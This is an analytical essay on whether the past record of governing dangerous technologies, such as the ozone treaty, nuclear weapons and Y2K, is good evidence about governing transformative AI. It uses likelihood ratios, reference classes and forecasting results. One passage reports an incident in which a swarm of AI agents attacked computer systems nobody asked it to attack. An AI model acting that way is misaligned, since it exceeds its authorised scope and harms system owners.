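# How much past governance success should count as evidence about governing transformative AI

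## The argument from past governance, and the terms it uses

People who argue about artificial intelligence (AI) policy often predict how governments, companies and international bodies will handle AI from how they handled dangerous technologies in the past. Optimists point out that no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, that regulators have made flying very safe, and that a treaty has phased out most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. They conclude that institutions will probably handle AI well too. Pessimists argue that institutions have often failed despite warnings, as they did before the 2008 financial crisis, and will probably fail again.

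Both arguments are about transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Governance covers the laws, treaties, regulators, standards and self-imposed rules that steer how people build and use a technology. The track record is the set of past cases in which institutions had to handle a technology or a risk, and their outcomes.

The same part of that record can support both arguments. In June 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced AI, gathered opinions on whether the world's leaders would cope with it. Two people quoted in Muehlhauser's *Elites and AI* (2013) draw opposite conclusions from nuclear weapons. Ken Taylor, a Stanford philosopher, pointed out that nuclear technology was developed in wartime, when the odds of people using it well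 were low, and expected superhuman AI to arrive in an equally bad setting. Jonah Sinick, a former researcher at the charity evaluator GiveWell, was struck that the world had built more than 10,000 nuclear weapons and used two. They agree on the facts, but Taylor focuses on the conditions in which the bomb appeared and Sinick on what happened afterwards. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, found reasons for both worry and hope in one essay. He thought it a bad sign that people had been dishonest with themselves about the nuclear danger, but he took hope from the United States giving up biological weapons unilaterally and without preconditions.

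### The argument for hope

Most appeals to history stop at the comparison. An exception is a slightly earlier post, from the end of May 2013, in which Muehlhauser (2013), in *Will the world's elites navigate the creation of AI just fine?*, laid out the hopeful case as a chain of premises. Muehlhauser credited the structure to Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, who did not necessarily endorse the details. Muehlhauser did not endorse the argument either. "Elites" are the world's main decision-makers, and "AI" means systems at human level and beyond. Lightly reworded, the chain runs:

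1. If visible signals come before AI, elites are likely to take safety measures.
2. Visible signals are likely to come before AI.
3. So elites will probably take safety measures.
4. If elites take safety measures, they will navigate the creation of AI just fine.

The claim that signals lead to measures relies most on past governance. The post cites effective action on the risk of asteroid impacts and the large resources going into climate change. It adds that self-interest may favour caution about AI more than it favours cutting emissions, and that information keeps getting easier to find. Muehlhauser objects that elites often fail to act effectively despite plenty of warning, and the post's examples of unwise handling are the 2008 crisis, the Iraq War and climate change. Climate change therefore appears on both sides, as it can be called a success if judged by effort and a failure if judged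 by results. The point about self-interest is also weaker than it looks. An AI disaster would hit the decision-makers too, but the burden of caution falls on whichever company or country slows down while everyone shares the benefit, which is much the same difficulty as with emissions.

The post draws on the history of technology to support its claim that signals will come. Conceptual insights often take years of small adjustments to produce results. Performance in vision, speech and games had mostly improved along smooth curves. Machines should match people on more tests at a faster rate as AI approaches, and researchers could chart how well AI systems improve AI. Muehlhauser still put the chance of no visible signals above 10%.

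Events since have favoured the hopeful side on this point. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, is among those now describing such signals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he reports that AI has begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and that in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked it to attack. The part of Muehlhauser's doubt that remains is that the most dangerous step may come much faster than the ones before it.

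If the signals have arrived, the argument depends more on how elites respond to them. PBS News (2026), introducing an interview with Senator Mark Warner, reported that by September 2026 the warnings were growing more urgent, researchers had resigned over safety and some industry leaders were asking for stronger oversight, yet Congress had not agreed on meaningful safeguards. Some American states had meanwhile passed laws that make AI developers disclose their safety procedures. Whether elites have "taken safety measures" therefore depends on how strong a measure must be to count. If a disclosure law is enough, it is plausible that signals lead to measures, but hard to believe that measures of that kind guarantee a good outcome. If only strong measures count, the last premise becomes more plausible, but the step from signals to measures becomes doubtful. The argument therefore needs a single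 meaning of "safety measures" that makes both premises plausible.

The last premise is the boldest because it is the only one without the word "likely". The post supports it by suggesting that leaders can find the best experts with simple rules of thumb, such as looking for Nobel prizes, that the AI designs easiest to build may also be easy to control, that people can use early AI systems to solve safety problems, and that arms races can be overcome. Muehlhauser replied only that the measures would probably be insufficient and that there was a lot more to spell out.

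*Elites and AI* contains some of this argument. The cryptographer Wei Dai predicted a last-minute scramble by elites to slow AI down, probably too late to matter. Paul Christiano, a researcher on the control of AI systems, expected people to meet each hard control problem after practising on slightly easier ones with slightly lower stakes. James Miller, an economist, thought that the United States and China could both see the danger and still race, because each would gain by going fast if the other went slowly. Anna Salamon of MIRI answered similar pessimism by arguing that nobody profits if AI runs away and kills everyone, so rivals have a strong reason to solve the problem together. Miller describes a game in which haste brings a large prize with some added risk of disaster, while Salamon describes one in which disaster is the outcome everyone has in view. Which of them is right depends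 a good deal on how likely the racers think disaster is.

A signal may also lead to the wrong measures. The discussion of *Lessons from the Iraq War for AI policy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the worry that an extreme misuse of AI could hand power to a faction that then chooses bad policies or carries them out terribly. On this view, a government could respond quickly and forcefully but make things worse.

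Muehlhauser noted that the argument is not deductively valid as it stands. One reason is that "likely" does not survive a chain of steps. Write *S* for visible signals, *M* for safety measures and *F* for things going fine. The probability that events follow the hopeful route all the way is

P(*S*) × P(*M* given *S*) × P(*F* given *S* and *M*).

If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.7, numbers chosen only for illustration, their product is about 0.44, so the whole route is less likely than not even though each step is more likely than not. The chance of a good outcome is at least that high, because AI might also turn out easy to control, or leaders might act without a warning. A record of past governance can help estimate how often institutions act when warned and how often their actions suffice. It is little help in estimating whether AI will give warning, which depends on the technology.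 Muehlhauser's own answer to the question in the title was "probably not".

### Reference classes and the two views

Asteroids and the Iraq War are hand-picked examples for opposite sides of the argument. Forecasters use the past in a more disciplined way. They start with a reference class, the set of past cases they consider similar enough to the new one to help predict it. They then calculate the base rate, which is how often an outcome occurred within that class. If institutions had contained twelve of the twenty dangerous technologies in a class, the base rate of containment would be 60%.

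Much of the disagreement is over which cases belong in the reference class. For example, MIRI's *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* (2013) reports that MIRI's researchers judged the danger from geomagnetic storms far too small to put them in the same class as advanced AI. The unit of counting matters too. Sinick's count of two bombs out of 10,000 gives a tiny rate, but one of the ten states that have built nuclear weapons has used them in war, which is a much less reassuring rate.

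Taking the outside view means forecasting from how often similar past cases have gone well, and setting aside at first the details that make the new case feel special. Taking the inside view means forecasting from the particular causes at work in the new case. Miller's prediction about a race between two militaries is an inside view because it is based on what each side stands to gain, not on the record of past arms races. Sinick's remark about nuclear weapons is a rough outside view. The argument for hope combines the two, using both past action on asteroids and conjectures about which AI designs will be easiest to build.

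Some people distrust base rates here on principle. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the picture of AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster, because the size of the risk depends on what developers and societies choose to do. This is right about risk, but past frequencies are still relevant because the outcomes in a reference class also depended on people's choices. A base rate summarises how people in that position have tended to choose and what happened as a result. It is a starting point that good evidence that this generation will choose better or worse can shift.

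### How much a past case counts

In probability theory, the likelihood ratio measures how much a piece of evidence counts for or against a claim. It is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

Suppose a householder hires a new plumber and thinks there is a 50% chance that the plumber is reliable. Reliable plumbers turn up on time for 90% of visits and unreliable ones for 60%. If the plumber turns up on time, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.6, or 1.5. The householder multiplies the odds by that ratio, so odds of 1 to 1 become 1.5 to 1, a probability of 60%. If the plumber is late, the ratio is 0.1 divided by 0.4, or 0.25, and the probability drops to 20%. One late visit changes the householder's estimate much more than one punctual visit, because even unreliable plumbers are on time more often than not. An event that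 is equally probable whether or not the plumber is reliable has a ratio of 1 and is no evidence either way, however impressive it may look.

Past governance sits at one more remove from the claim. Using the ozone treaty to predict the handling of AI is like using the plumber's punctuality to predict how well the same person would rewire the house. The inference has to run through something that the two jobs share, such as a general competence of institutions at facing common dangers. Some invented numbers show what this does to the ratio:

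- Institutions are as likely to be generally competent as not.
- Competent institutions had a 90% chance of solving the ozone problem, and incompetent ones 60%.
- Competent institutions have a 70% chance of handling AI well, and incompetent ones 30%.
- Competence is the only thing that connects the two problems.

If AI is going to go well, there is a 70% chance that institutions are competent, so the probability of the ozone success is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.81. If AI is going to go badly, the chance of competence is only 30%, and the probability of the success is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.69. The likelihood ratio is 0.81 / 0.69, or about 1.17, compared with 1.5 for the plumber. The success raises the probability that AI will go well from 50% to 54%. A failure over ozone would have lowered it to 38%.

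The calculation is simplified, but it makes a vague disagreement fairly precise. Two people can agree on everything that happened with ozone and still disagree about how often bad institutions would have succeeded anyway, or about how much handling AI depends on the same competence. People who think AI is too new for any precedent to apply are in effect setting the 70% and the 30% equal. The ratio is then 1, and the ozone treaty isn't evidence either way.

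### Who appeals to history, and for what

In the debate of 2025 and 2026, few writers use the record of past governance only to make a forecast, and most use it to argue for action. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, come closest to the hopeful argument. They write that the world has governed global risks from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases and must now do the same for AI. This claim needs less support from history than a prediction that the world will govern AI, because a few successes are enough to show that it can be done. Ramzanali and Lenhart start from failure in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (2026). They argue that Congress should create a new expert agency because the United States never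 regulated the markets run by the big technology companies and has piled up makeshift policy for decades. Both papers call for more government action, though one cites past success and the other past failure.

Other writers borrow regulatory designs from the past. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei compares today's AI to cars, airplanes and drugs, and proposes a regulator modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, with rules closer to those for nuclear materials if the danger grows. He also wants outside evaluators inside AI companies, and cites the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. He complains that policy moves far more slowly than AI. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) raises a similar worry, that the treaties that worked in arms control may be too slow for software. According to the review *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025),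 scholars of nuclear history tend to treat the Baruch Plan, the failed American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control, as a warning. Some also find it encouraging that governments seriously considered something so radical. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, who publish under the banner "AI as Normal Technology", take a position between confidence and alarm in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They regard existing institutions as a source of stability that needs serious reform.

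People who think the fears themselves are the problem cite a different history, one of past alarms. Before the current debate, the venture capital firm a16z had argued that every important technology, from electric lighting to the internet, set off a moral panic. Lind (2026), in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, compares fears of AI extinction to the panic over the pandemic. This history bears on how large the danger is, but not on whether institutions could handle a danger that proved real.

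Because so many conclusions rest on the same history, the order of the analysis matters. One has to define the claim and what would count as success before choosing cases, and choose the cases before counting their outcomes. The next step is to correct for luck and missing cases. It is worth testing whether a result carries over to AI, considering the objection that no result can, and adding the short record of AI governance since 2023 only after those corrections. The last step is to turn the remaining evidence into a weight that a decision-maker can use.

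## Deciding what the record is meant to show and what counts as success

People who say "we have governed dangerous technology before" may be predicting any of five things about transformative AI:

1. Institutions will respond to the danger at all.
2. They will respond in time.
3. Their response will prevent irreversible harm.
4. They will do this at a tolerable cost.
5. A particular instrument, such as a treaty or a licensing agency, will work.

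Robinson and Üzümcü argue that the world has governed global risks and must now govern AI. For this, they need to show little more than that institutions can respond. Muehlhauser's hopeful chain ends with things going "just fine", so it also requires the response to come in time and prevent irreversible harm. Amodei's proposal for a regulator modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration depends on a particular instrument working.

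A single success can be strong evidence for one of these claims and almost no evidence for another. Suppose governments sign a treaty that ends a slow, reversible kind of pollution. To use invented numbers, suppose the chance that they would sign was 50% if governments are able to limit a profitable product, and 2% if they almost never manage it. The likelihood ratio is 25, so the treaty is strong evidence that governments can act, but it is almost no evidence that they can prevent irreversible harm. Because the pollution was reversible, governments that need several attempts to get a policy right would have succeeded nearly as often as governments that get it right the first time, so the ratio for that claim is close to 1.

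### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy ozone, is often cited as an example of successful governance. Ozone in the stratosphere screens out ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer and cataracts. The best-known ozone-destroying chemicals were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), cheap and stable gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foams and for cleaning electronics.

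Institutions did respond, but in two bursts with a long gap between them. *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua, 2023) begins its account in 1974, when two chemists, Molina and Rowland, proposed that CFCs were breaking down ozone. In 1977 the US Congress banned CFCs in aerosols from the following year, and Canada, Switzerland and the Scandinavian countries took similar steps. These restrictions were easy to adopt because pump sprays already existed. When the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed freezing other uses in 1980, industry blocked it. Manufacturers stopped researching substitutes around 1981 because they expected the new chemicals to cost two to five times as much and saw no regulation coming. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, agreeing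 to halve CFCs by 1998, and amendments in 1990 and 1992 extended this to a complete ban and added more chemicals.

Whether the ozone treaty came in time depends on the starting date. It came thirteen years after the theory and two years after the discovery of the hole. In *The emergence of human influence on the ozone layer by the 1960s*, Guan, Santer and colleagues (2026) used climate models to work out when today's satellites, had they existed in 1950, could have distinguished the damage from natural variation. The damage would have been detectable by 1957 in the upper stratosphere over the tropics, mainly because of carbon tetrachloride, an industrial solvent in wide use since the 1930s. Over Antarctica it would have been detectable by 1976, about a decade before anyone observed the loss there. Counted from 1957, the treaty was thirty years late, although nobody at the time could have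 seen the first signs.

Governments look much quicker if we measure their response from scientific proof. They signed the Montreal Protocol before March 1988, when scientists firmly tied the ozone hole to CFCs. In a brief review for MIRI, Sinick thought the case might be an example of surprising swiftness but noted a debate over whether the response was prompt enough. That debate is hard to settle because the ozone problem had no sharp deadline. Each year of delay made the damage worse, but no single year put it beyond repair. The case is therefore weak evidence about whether institutions can meet a deadline when missing it would do irreparable harm.

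The ozone case is also weak evidence about irreversible harm, because the ozone layer recovers as the chemicals slowly leave the atmosphere. The 2022 scientific assessment, as reported in Down To Earth's *World Ozone Day*, projects that if current policies continue, ozone will return to its 1980 level by 2040 over most of the world, by 2045 over the Arctic and by 2066 over Antarctica. In 2017–2020, ozone over most of the globe was still 2% below its 1964–1980 average, according to *Near-future rocket launches could slow ozone recovery*. Governments limited the harm and began to reverse it, but they did not prevent it, and a cancer caused by the extra ultraviolet light is permanent for the person who gets it.

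Reversibility also gave governments a chance to correct their mistakes. During the negotiations, EPA officials said publicly that only an immediate cut of 85% would stop chlorine from building up in the atmosphere. The treaty as signed called for a 50% cut over a decade, which was too weak. It succeeded because governments were able to strengthen it later.

Nobody can judge the ozone layer's recovery from one year's hole. The United Nations weather agency, WMO (2026), ranked the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring, as the American agency NOAA (2026) reported, because an unusually strong ring of winds around Antarctica had trapped cold air there. A better measure is NASA scientist Paul Newman's estimate that the 2026 hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals were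 still at their 2000 peak.

The record on cost is good. In 1975 a spokesman for DuPont, the largest producer, warned that industries tied to CFCs contributed $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed 200,000 people. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe 1997) reports that the substitutes were expected to sell for five to ten times the price of the main CFCs. But CFCs were a small part of the price of a refrigerator, and electronics companies switched to cleaning circuit boards with water-based solutions, or to processes that needed no cleaning, without waiting for DuPont's replacement. Richer countries also pay into a fund that helps poorer ones comply. In November 2026, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty, governments agreed on $695 million for 2027–2029, about half of it left over from earlier years.

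Those sums do not include the warming caused by hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), strong greenhouse gases that replaced CFCs in many uses. Governments had to agree on a further amendment at Kigali in 2016 to phase them down.

### What the treaty itself caused

A success supports the claim about the instrument only if the instrument helped cause it. The instrument's effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Dugoua calculates that world production and consumption of CFCs fell by more than 80% within a decade of the treaty. If companies were about to abandon CFCs anyway, the treaty caused little of that fall.

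DuPont's behaviour gives some reason to think they were. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, the two main CFCs had not been very profitable since the late 1970s. The substitutes were harder to make, so the company could expect fewer competitors and higher margins. DuPont endorsed international limits in 1986. In March 1988, within a week of a scientific panel's report on ozone loss, it announced that it would stop making CFCs. According to Dialogue Earth, DuPont had identified one leading substitute, HFC-134a, in 1976 and patented a process for making it in 1980.

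However, DuPont's substitutes could not compete while customers were free to buy the cheaper product, so the company needed governments to create the market. Its commercial interest helps explain why the treaty was easy to sign, but doesn't show that DuPont would have switched without government action. It might have switched under American law alone, since company officials expected strict domestic regulation and preferred a weaker international regime.

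Economists have tried to measure the treaty's effect directly. In *The voluntary provision of a pure public good*, Murdoch and Sandler (1997) asked whether the cuts of the late 1980s looked like cooperation and concluded that they were consistent with each country doing what was best for itself, given what the others were doing. In *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer*, Sandler and Murdoch reported that national income and two measures of countries' preferences explained most of the differences in how much countries cut. On this view, the treaty codified cuts that governments would have made anyway.

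Wagner (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good?*, objected that many of the emission figures were estimates filled in where data were missing, and that they overstated the cuts compared with what countries had reported to the United Nations. Murdoch and Sandler (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good and the Montreal Protocol*, replied that these were the figures policymakers had at the time. That is a fair defence if the question is what governments believed when they acted, but not if it is how far emissions actually fell. Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, had already reached the opposite conclusion to Murdoch and Sandler's by comparing expected emissions with and without cooperation.

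Dugoua measured research instead of emissions, counting American patents and scientific articles that mentioned any of 14 candidate substitutes for CFCs. She compared them with patents and articles on a group of air pollutants that have similar industrial uses but no connection with ozone. Work on the substitutes was flat before 1987. Afterwards, relative to the comparison group, patents rose by about 400% and articles by about 500%. A second method, which builds a weighted mix of the comparison chemicals to mimic the substitutes, gave smaller increases of about 135% and 180%.

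These results count against the popular story that substitutes were ready to use before the treaty. Chemists had known of the molecules for decades, but companies still had to learn how toxic they were, how to make them cheaply in bulk and how to redesign equipment around them. Dugoua also considers whether companies had finished this work in secret and held back their patents until the treaty. If so, patenting should have jumped at once, but it rose gradually, and the increase became statistically significant only in 1989.

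The treaty probably didn't cause the whole increase. The comparison group can account for general changes in chemical research, but not for other events that affected only the ozone problem. The proof against CFCs and DuPont's announcement both came in March 1988, early enough to have prompted some of the 1989 patents. Dugoua checks for consumer pressure and finds that patents rose about as much for substitutes not used in consumer appliances. But companies may also have been reacting to the prospect of tougher national laws.

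Dugoua's conclusion and Murdoch and Sandler's may both be right, because they studied different stages. The first target may have been close to what countries would have done anyway, but it was binding, and the treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out, so companies could count on a market for substitutes. The companies' research then lowered the cost of a complete ban enough for governments to agree to one. If so, the treaty worked by setting a modest but enforceable limit that governments tightened as alternatives improved. This is a much narrower lesson than "treaties work", and it doesn't even cover everything in the same treaty, since governments had far more trouble phasing out methyl bromide, a pesticide.

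### Four standards of success

Anyone scoring past cases also has to decide what counts as a success. Four standards are common: governments adopted a rule, people obeyed it, the harm was avoided, or the harm was avoided and the downsides were tolerable.

The Montreal Protocol does very well on adoption. It is one of the rare treaties that every country has ratified, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. Compliance has also been good. The Ozone Secretariat puts the phase-out of ozone-depleting substances at 99.5%, and its briefing note for the tenth anniversary of the Kigali amendment, *Kigali Amendment* (2026), reports that almost all parties have met their first targets for HFCs. However, atmospheric measurements of HFC-23, a very potent greenhouse gas, do not match what countries report. At their meeting in November 2026, governments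 could not agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations or on further measures against illegal trade.

Full compliance with the treaty would not prevent all the harm, because the treaty exempts chemicals that companies use as raw material for making other chemicals. Negotiators assumed that only 0.5% of this material would escape into the air and that production would decline. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, now put the typical figure at 3.6%, and production has been rising. They estimate that these emissions could delay the recovery of ozone at middle latitudes by about seven years.

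For most dangers the gap between the standards is wider than it is for ozone. Here is an invented record of twenty past cases:

| Standard | Cases that meet it | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Governments adopted a rule | 16 | 80% |
| People obeyed the rule | 11 | 55% |
| The harm was avoided | 8 | 40% |
| The harm was avoided at a tolerable cost | 6 | 30% |

An optimist can report an 80% success rate and a pessimist 30% while agreeing on the facts of every case, because they define success differently. Changing the definition partway through an argument is a more serious mistake. Someone who counts the sixteen adopted rules as successes and concludes that AI has an 80% chance of going well has switched from adoption to outcomes, and their estimate is double the rate that the record supports.

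Pessimists can make the same mistake in reverse. Jenish (2025), in *Lessons for COP30*, argues that environmental treaties consistently fail, with the Montreal Protocol as a notable exception, but judges them by harm, citing rising greenhouse gas emissions and declining biodiversity. The Kyoto Protocol committed rich countries to cut their emissions to 5% below the 1990 level, but it set no binding targets for large emitters such as India and China. Every country with a target could have met it while world emissions kept rising. So even if Kyoto failed as climate policy, that alone is poor evidence that countries break their promises.

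Jenish also wants treaties to be stringent, meaning that they make states act differently than they would have otherwise. A critic who insists on this will count far fewer successes, because the treaty must have caused the change. That requirement is reasonable for deciding whether to negotiate a treaty, but too strict for someone who only wants to predict how things will turn out, because a danger is gone even if companies removed it for their own profit.

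The standard for success should match the forecast. Past adoption of laws is the relevant record for predicting whether Congress will pass an AI law, but analysts should count harms avoided if they want to predict whether people will come through the arrival of transformative AI without a catastrophe. They should choose the standard before they start counting and apply it to every case, including those that weaken their conclusion.

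### When prevention looks like a false alarm

Harm avoided is the hardest standard to apply, because a danger that institutions prevented and a danger that never existed can leave the same evidence. The year-2000 computer problem is the classic example. Many older programs stored years as two digits, which made 2000 indistinguishable from 1900. Experts feared failures in banking, electricity supply and other essential services, and governments and companies spent an estimated hundreds of billions of dollars on checks and repairs. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. Some people concluded that the repairs had worked, and others that the danger had been a hoax.

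The quiet New Year can't settle whether the danger was real, because both sides would have predicted it, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. Computers that nobody repaired provide better evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that an unrepaired system had a 30% chance of serious failure if the danger was real and a 1% chance if it was not. One failure would then favour the view that the danger was real by 30 to 1. One unrepaired system that ran normally would favour the sceptics by only about 1.4 to 1, but twenty such systems, if independent, would favour them by about 1,000 to 1.

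The evidence on Y2K repairs is mixed. Programmers found and corrected many date faults before the deadline, so the problem was real. But countries and small businesses that started late and spent little also had few serious failures. This counts against the claim that the spending prevented a catastrophe, but it isn't decisive, because late starters could install software that suppliers had already corrected, and many of them relied less on old computers. Most plausibly, the repairs prevented a lot of real trouble in older systems, and some of the spending achieved very little.

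Even so, the case is useful for some of the five claims. It is better evidence than the ozone treaty that institutions can act in time, because they met a fixed deadline. It is also good evidence that they will spend heavily on a danger before it has done much damage. But everyone knew the date decades ahead, and a programmer could find the fault by reading the code. The case should count for only a fraction of a success as evidence that institutions can prevent a catastrophe, since nobody knows how bad things would otherwise have been.

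The ozone case is easier to count as a success partly because governments acted late. Scientists can measure the hole and use models to estimate how much worse it would have become. If governments had banned the chemicals in 1960, before the hole appeared, people might now cite the ban as a costly overreaction.

### What several successes add up to

Optimists usually cite several successes together, and it is possible to work out roughly how much the repetition adds. The numbers here are again illustrative. Suppose institutions are either broadly competent or able to manage only easy problems, and that the two are equally likely. Broadly competent institutions succeed in 90% of past cases. The others succeed in 60%, because many past problems were easy. One success therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, the same as the plumber's punctual visit. If four successes are independent, the ratios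 multiply:

1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 ≈ 5.1

The odds of broad competence go from 1 to 1 to about 5 to 1, a probability of about 84%.

Independence here means that, given the kind of institutions the world has, one success doesn't make the next more likely. This condition often fails. Suppose the four cases form two pairs, and within each pair a single cause, such as one powerful government pushing for both agreements, decided both outcomes. Then there are only two separate pieces of evidence, and the ratio is 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25. If one cause decided all four outcomes, the ratio is 1.5, the same as for a single success.

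The result also depends on how much credit institutions deserve for a success. Someone who thinks DuPont's interests made the ozone treaty almost inevitable should believe that weak institutions would have achieved it too, perhaps 80% of the time. The ratio for that success then drops to about 1.1, and four independent successes of that kind give a ratio of only 1.6. A failure is much stronger evidence than a success. With the original numbers its ratio is 0.25, the same as for the plumber's late visit, so a single failure reduces the ratio for four independent successes from about 5.1 to about 1.3.

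These ratios are about the competence of institutions, not about AI itself. If competent institutions have a 70% chance of handling AI well and others have a 30% chance, as in the earlier ozone example, one success raises the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 54%, and four independent successes raise it to about 63%. More successes can never raise it above 70%, which is the chance if institutions are certain to be competent.

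## Choosing which past cases to compare with AI

The invented record of twenty cases left out the step of choosing them. A list of weapons would contain mostly things that armies wanted and diplomats tried to limit, while a list of consumer products would contain mostly things that companies sold for years before anyone noticed the harm. Transformative AI has something in common with both lists, and also with electricity, which changed almost every industry. Each list could have a different success rate, so the choice of cases can determine the conclusion.

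### The reference class problem

The English logician John Venn described this difficulty in 1866. He imagined that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people but helps nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. Both statistics can be true at once. John Smith, an Englishman with tuberculosis, belongs to both groups. His chance of benefiting from a move to Madeira is at most 10% if we judge by English people and 90% if we judge by people with tuberculosis. More data on each group would make both figures more precise but would not bring them closer together.

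The natural remedy is to look at English people who have tuberculosis. Hans Reichenbach, a German philosopher of science, proposed the general rule of using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. But there are many ways to narrow a class. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) describes a life insurer that wants to know the chance that a customer, Alice, will die within a year. No past customer matches Alice in every respect, so the insurer has to ignore some differences to get enough cases, and the death rate it finds depends on which differences it ignores.

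Insurers can cope with this because they make the same kind of prediction thousands of times. Roth and Tolbert argue that when two statistical models disagree about a large group of people, the insurer can check what happened to that group and learn that at least one model is wrong. Nobody can run that check on the arrival of transformative AI, which will probably happen only once.

Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that each of the main interpretations of probability has its own version of the problem, including those that define a probability as a frequency or as a person's degree of belief. Someone who calls the chance of good AI governance a personal judgement still has to decide how much that judgement should depend on AI being a military technology and how much on its being a commercial product.

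### Why forecasters start from past cases

Forecasters use reference classes despite this problem because people who look only at the case in front of them often forecast badly. In 1993 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the management scholar Dan Lovallo described a team Kahneman had been on that wrote a school curriculum in Israel. The members guessed that they needed another 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the others had taken seven to ten years. The team finished eight years later. The expert had already known about the other teams when making much the same guess as everyone else.

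Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish planning researcher, and two colleagues later found the same optimism on a much larger scale. They studied 258 rail, road, bridge and tunnel projects in 20 countries, and about nine in ten had cost more than forecast. The average overrun was 28% for all projects and 45% for rail. A planner who expects a railway to cost $1 billion should therefore start from about $1.45 billion, and go lower only with a good reason to think this one is different. Flyvbjerg suspected that promoters often understated costs on purpose to win approval. This matters for AI because a company's promises about safety also come from people who want permission to build.

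The largest test of forecasting methods was a tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services, ran from 2011 to 2015. Five teams and a control group gave probabilities for hundreds of world events. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo 2019) reviews the results. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist, and Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers. The team's error was 60% lower than the control group's in the first year and 78% lower in the second.

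The organisers measured error with the Brier score, the average squared distance between the forecast and what happened, so lower scores are better. Random guessing would have scored 0.53 in the second year. A forecaster who always says 80% and is right 80% of the time scores 0.32, and the best individual scored 0.14. Each year the project called its top 2% "superforecasters", and about 70% of them kept that status the following year, so luck can't explain most of their success.

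Two findings support the use of reference classes in particular. The project gave some volunteers, chosen at random, about an hour of training in probability and the outside view, and they were more accurate than the others in all four years. Trained volunteers also labelled the principles behind their forecasts, and the use of reference classes was the only principle with a significant positive link to accuracy. But the training covered many other things, and the labels show only a correlation. Questions with an obvious reference class may have been easier. Tetlock advises starting with the outside view and then adjusting it with the inside view.

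The tournament's questions limit what it can show about AI. Most were about geopolitics, such as whether a clash in the South China Sea would kill anyone in 2013, and most resolved within a year. The organisers also chose questions for which a sensible answer lay between 10% and 90%. Kokotajlo notes that such events seem somewhat predictable up to two years ahead, and much harder to predict at five, ten or twenty. The tournament is therefore good evidence for using base rates to predict whether Congress will pass a particular AI law by the end of next year, but weak evidence for using them to predict whether institutions will prevent irreversible harm over several decades.

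### How forecasters did on AI

A later tournament asked about AI directly. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts to predict threats to humanity and nearer events connected with them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the 38 questions, out of 172, that had known answers. On four measures of AI progress, both groups had thought the actual result unlikely:

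| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI's score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

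The experts were less wrong in every row. Multiplying the four ratios gives a combined ratio of about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' picture of AI over the superforecasters'. The true ratio is much lower, because multiplying assumes the results are independent, and they are far from it. The same improvements in language models contributed to all four. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

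Forecasters who rely on the past can also overestimate new technology, and the same tournament contains examples. The experts' median forecast was that machines would remove 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it turned out to be. A reference class of "promising new technologies" would have included both AI and carbon removal, but forecasters underestimated progress in AI and overestimated it in carbon removal.

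Simple rules based on the past did well overall. Individual forecasters failed to beat two such rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The institute says this is because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. The median of all the forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, but there was no evidence that it beat extending the trend.

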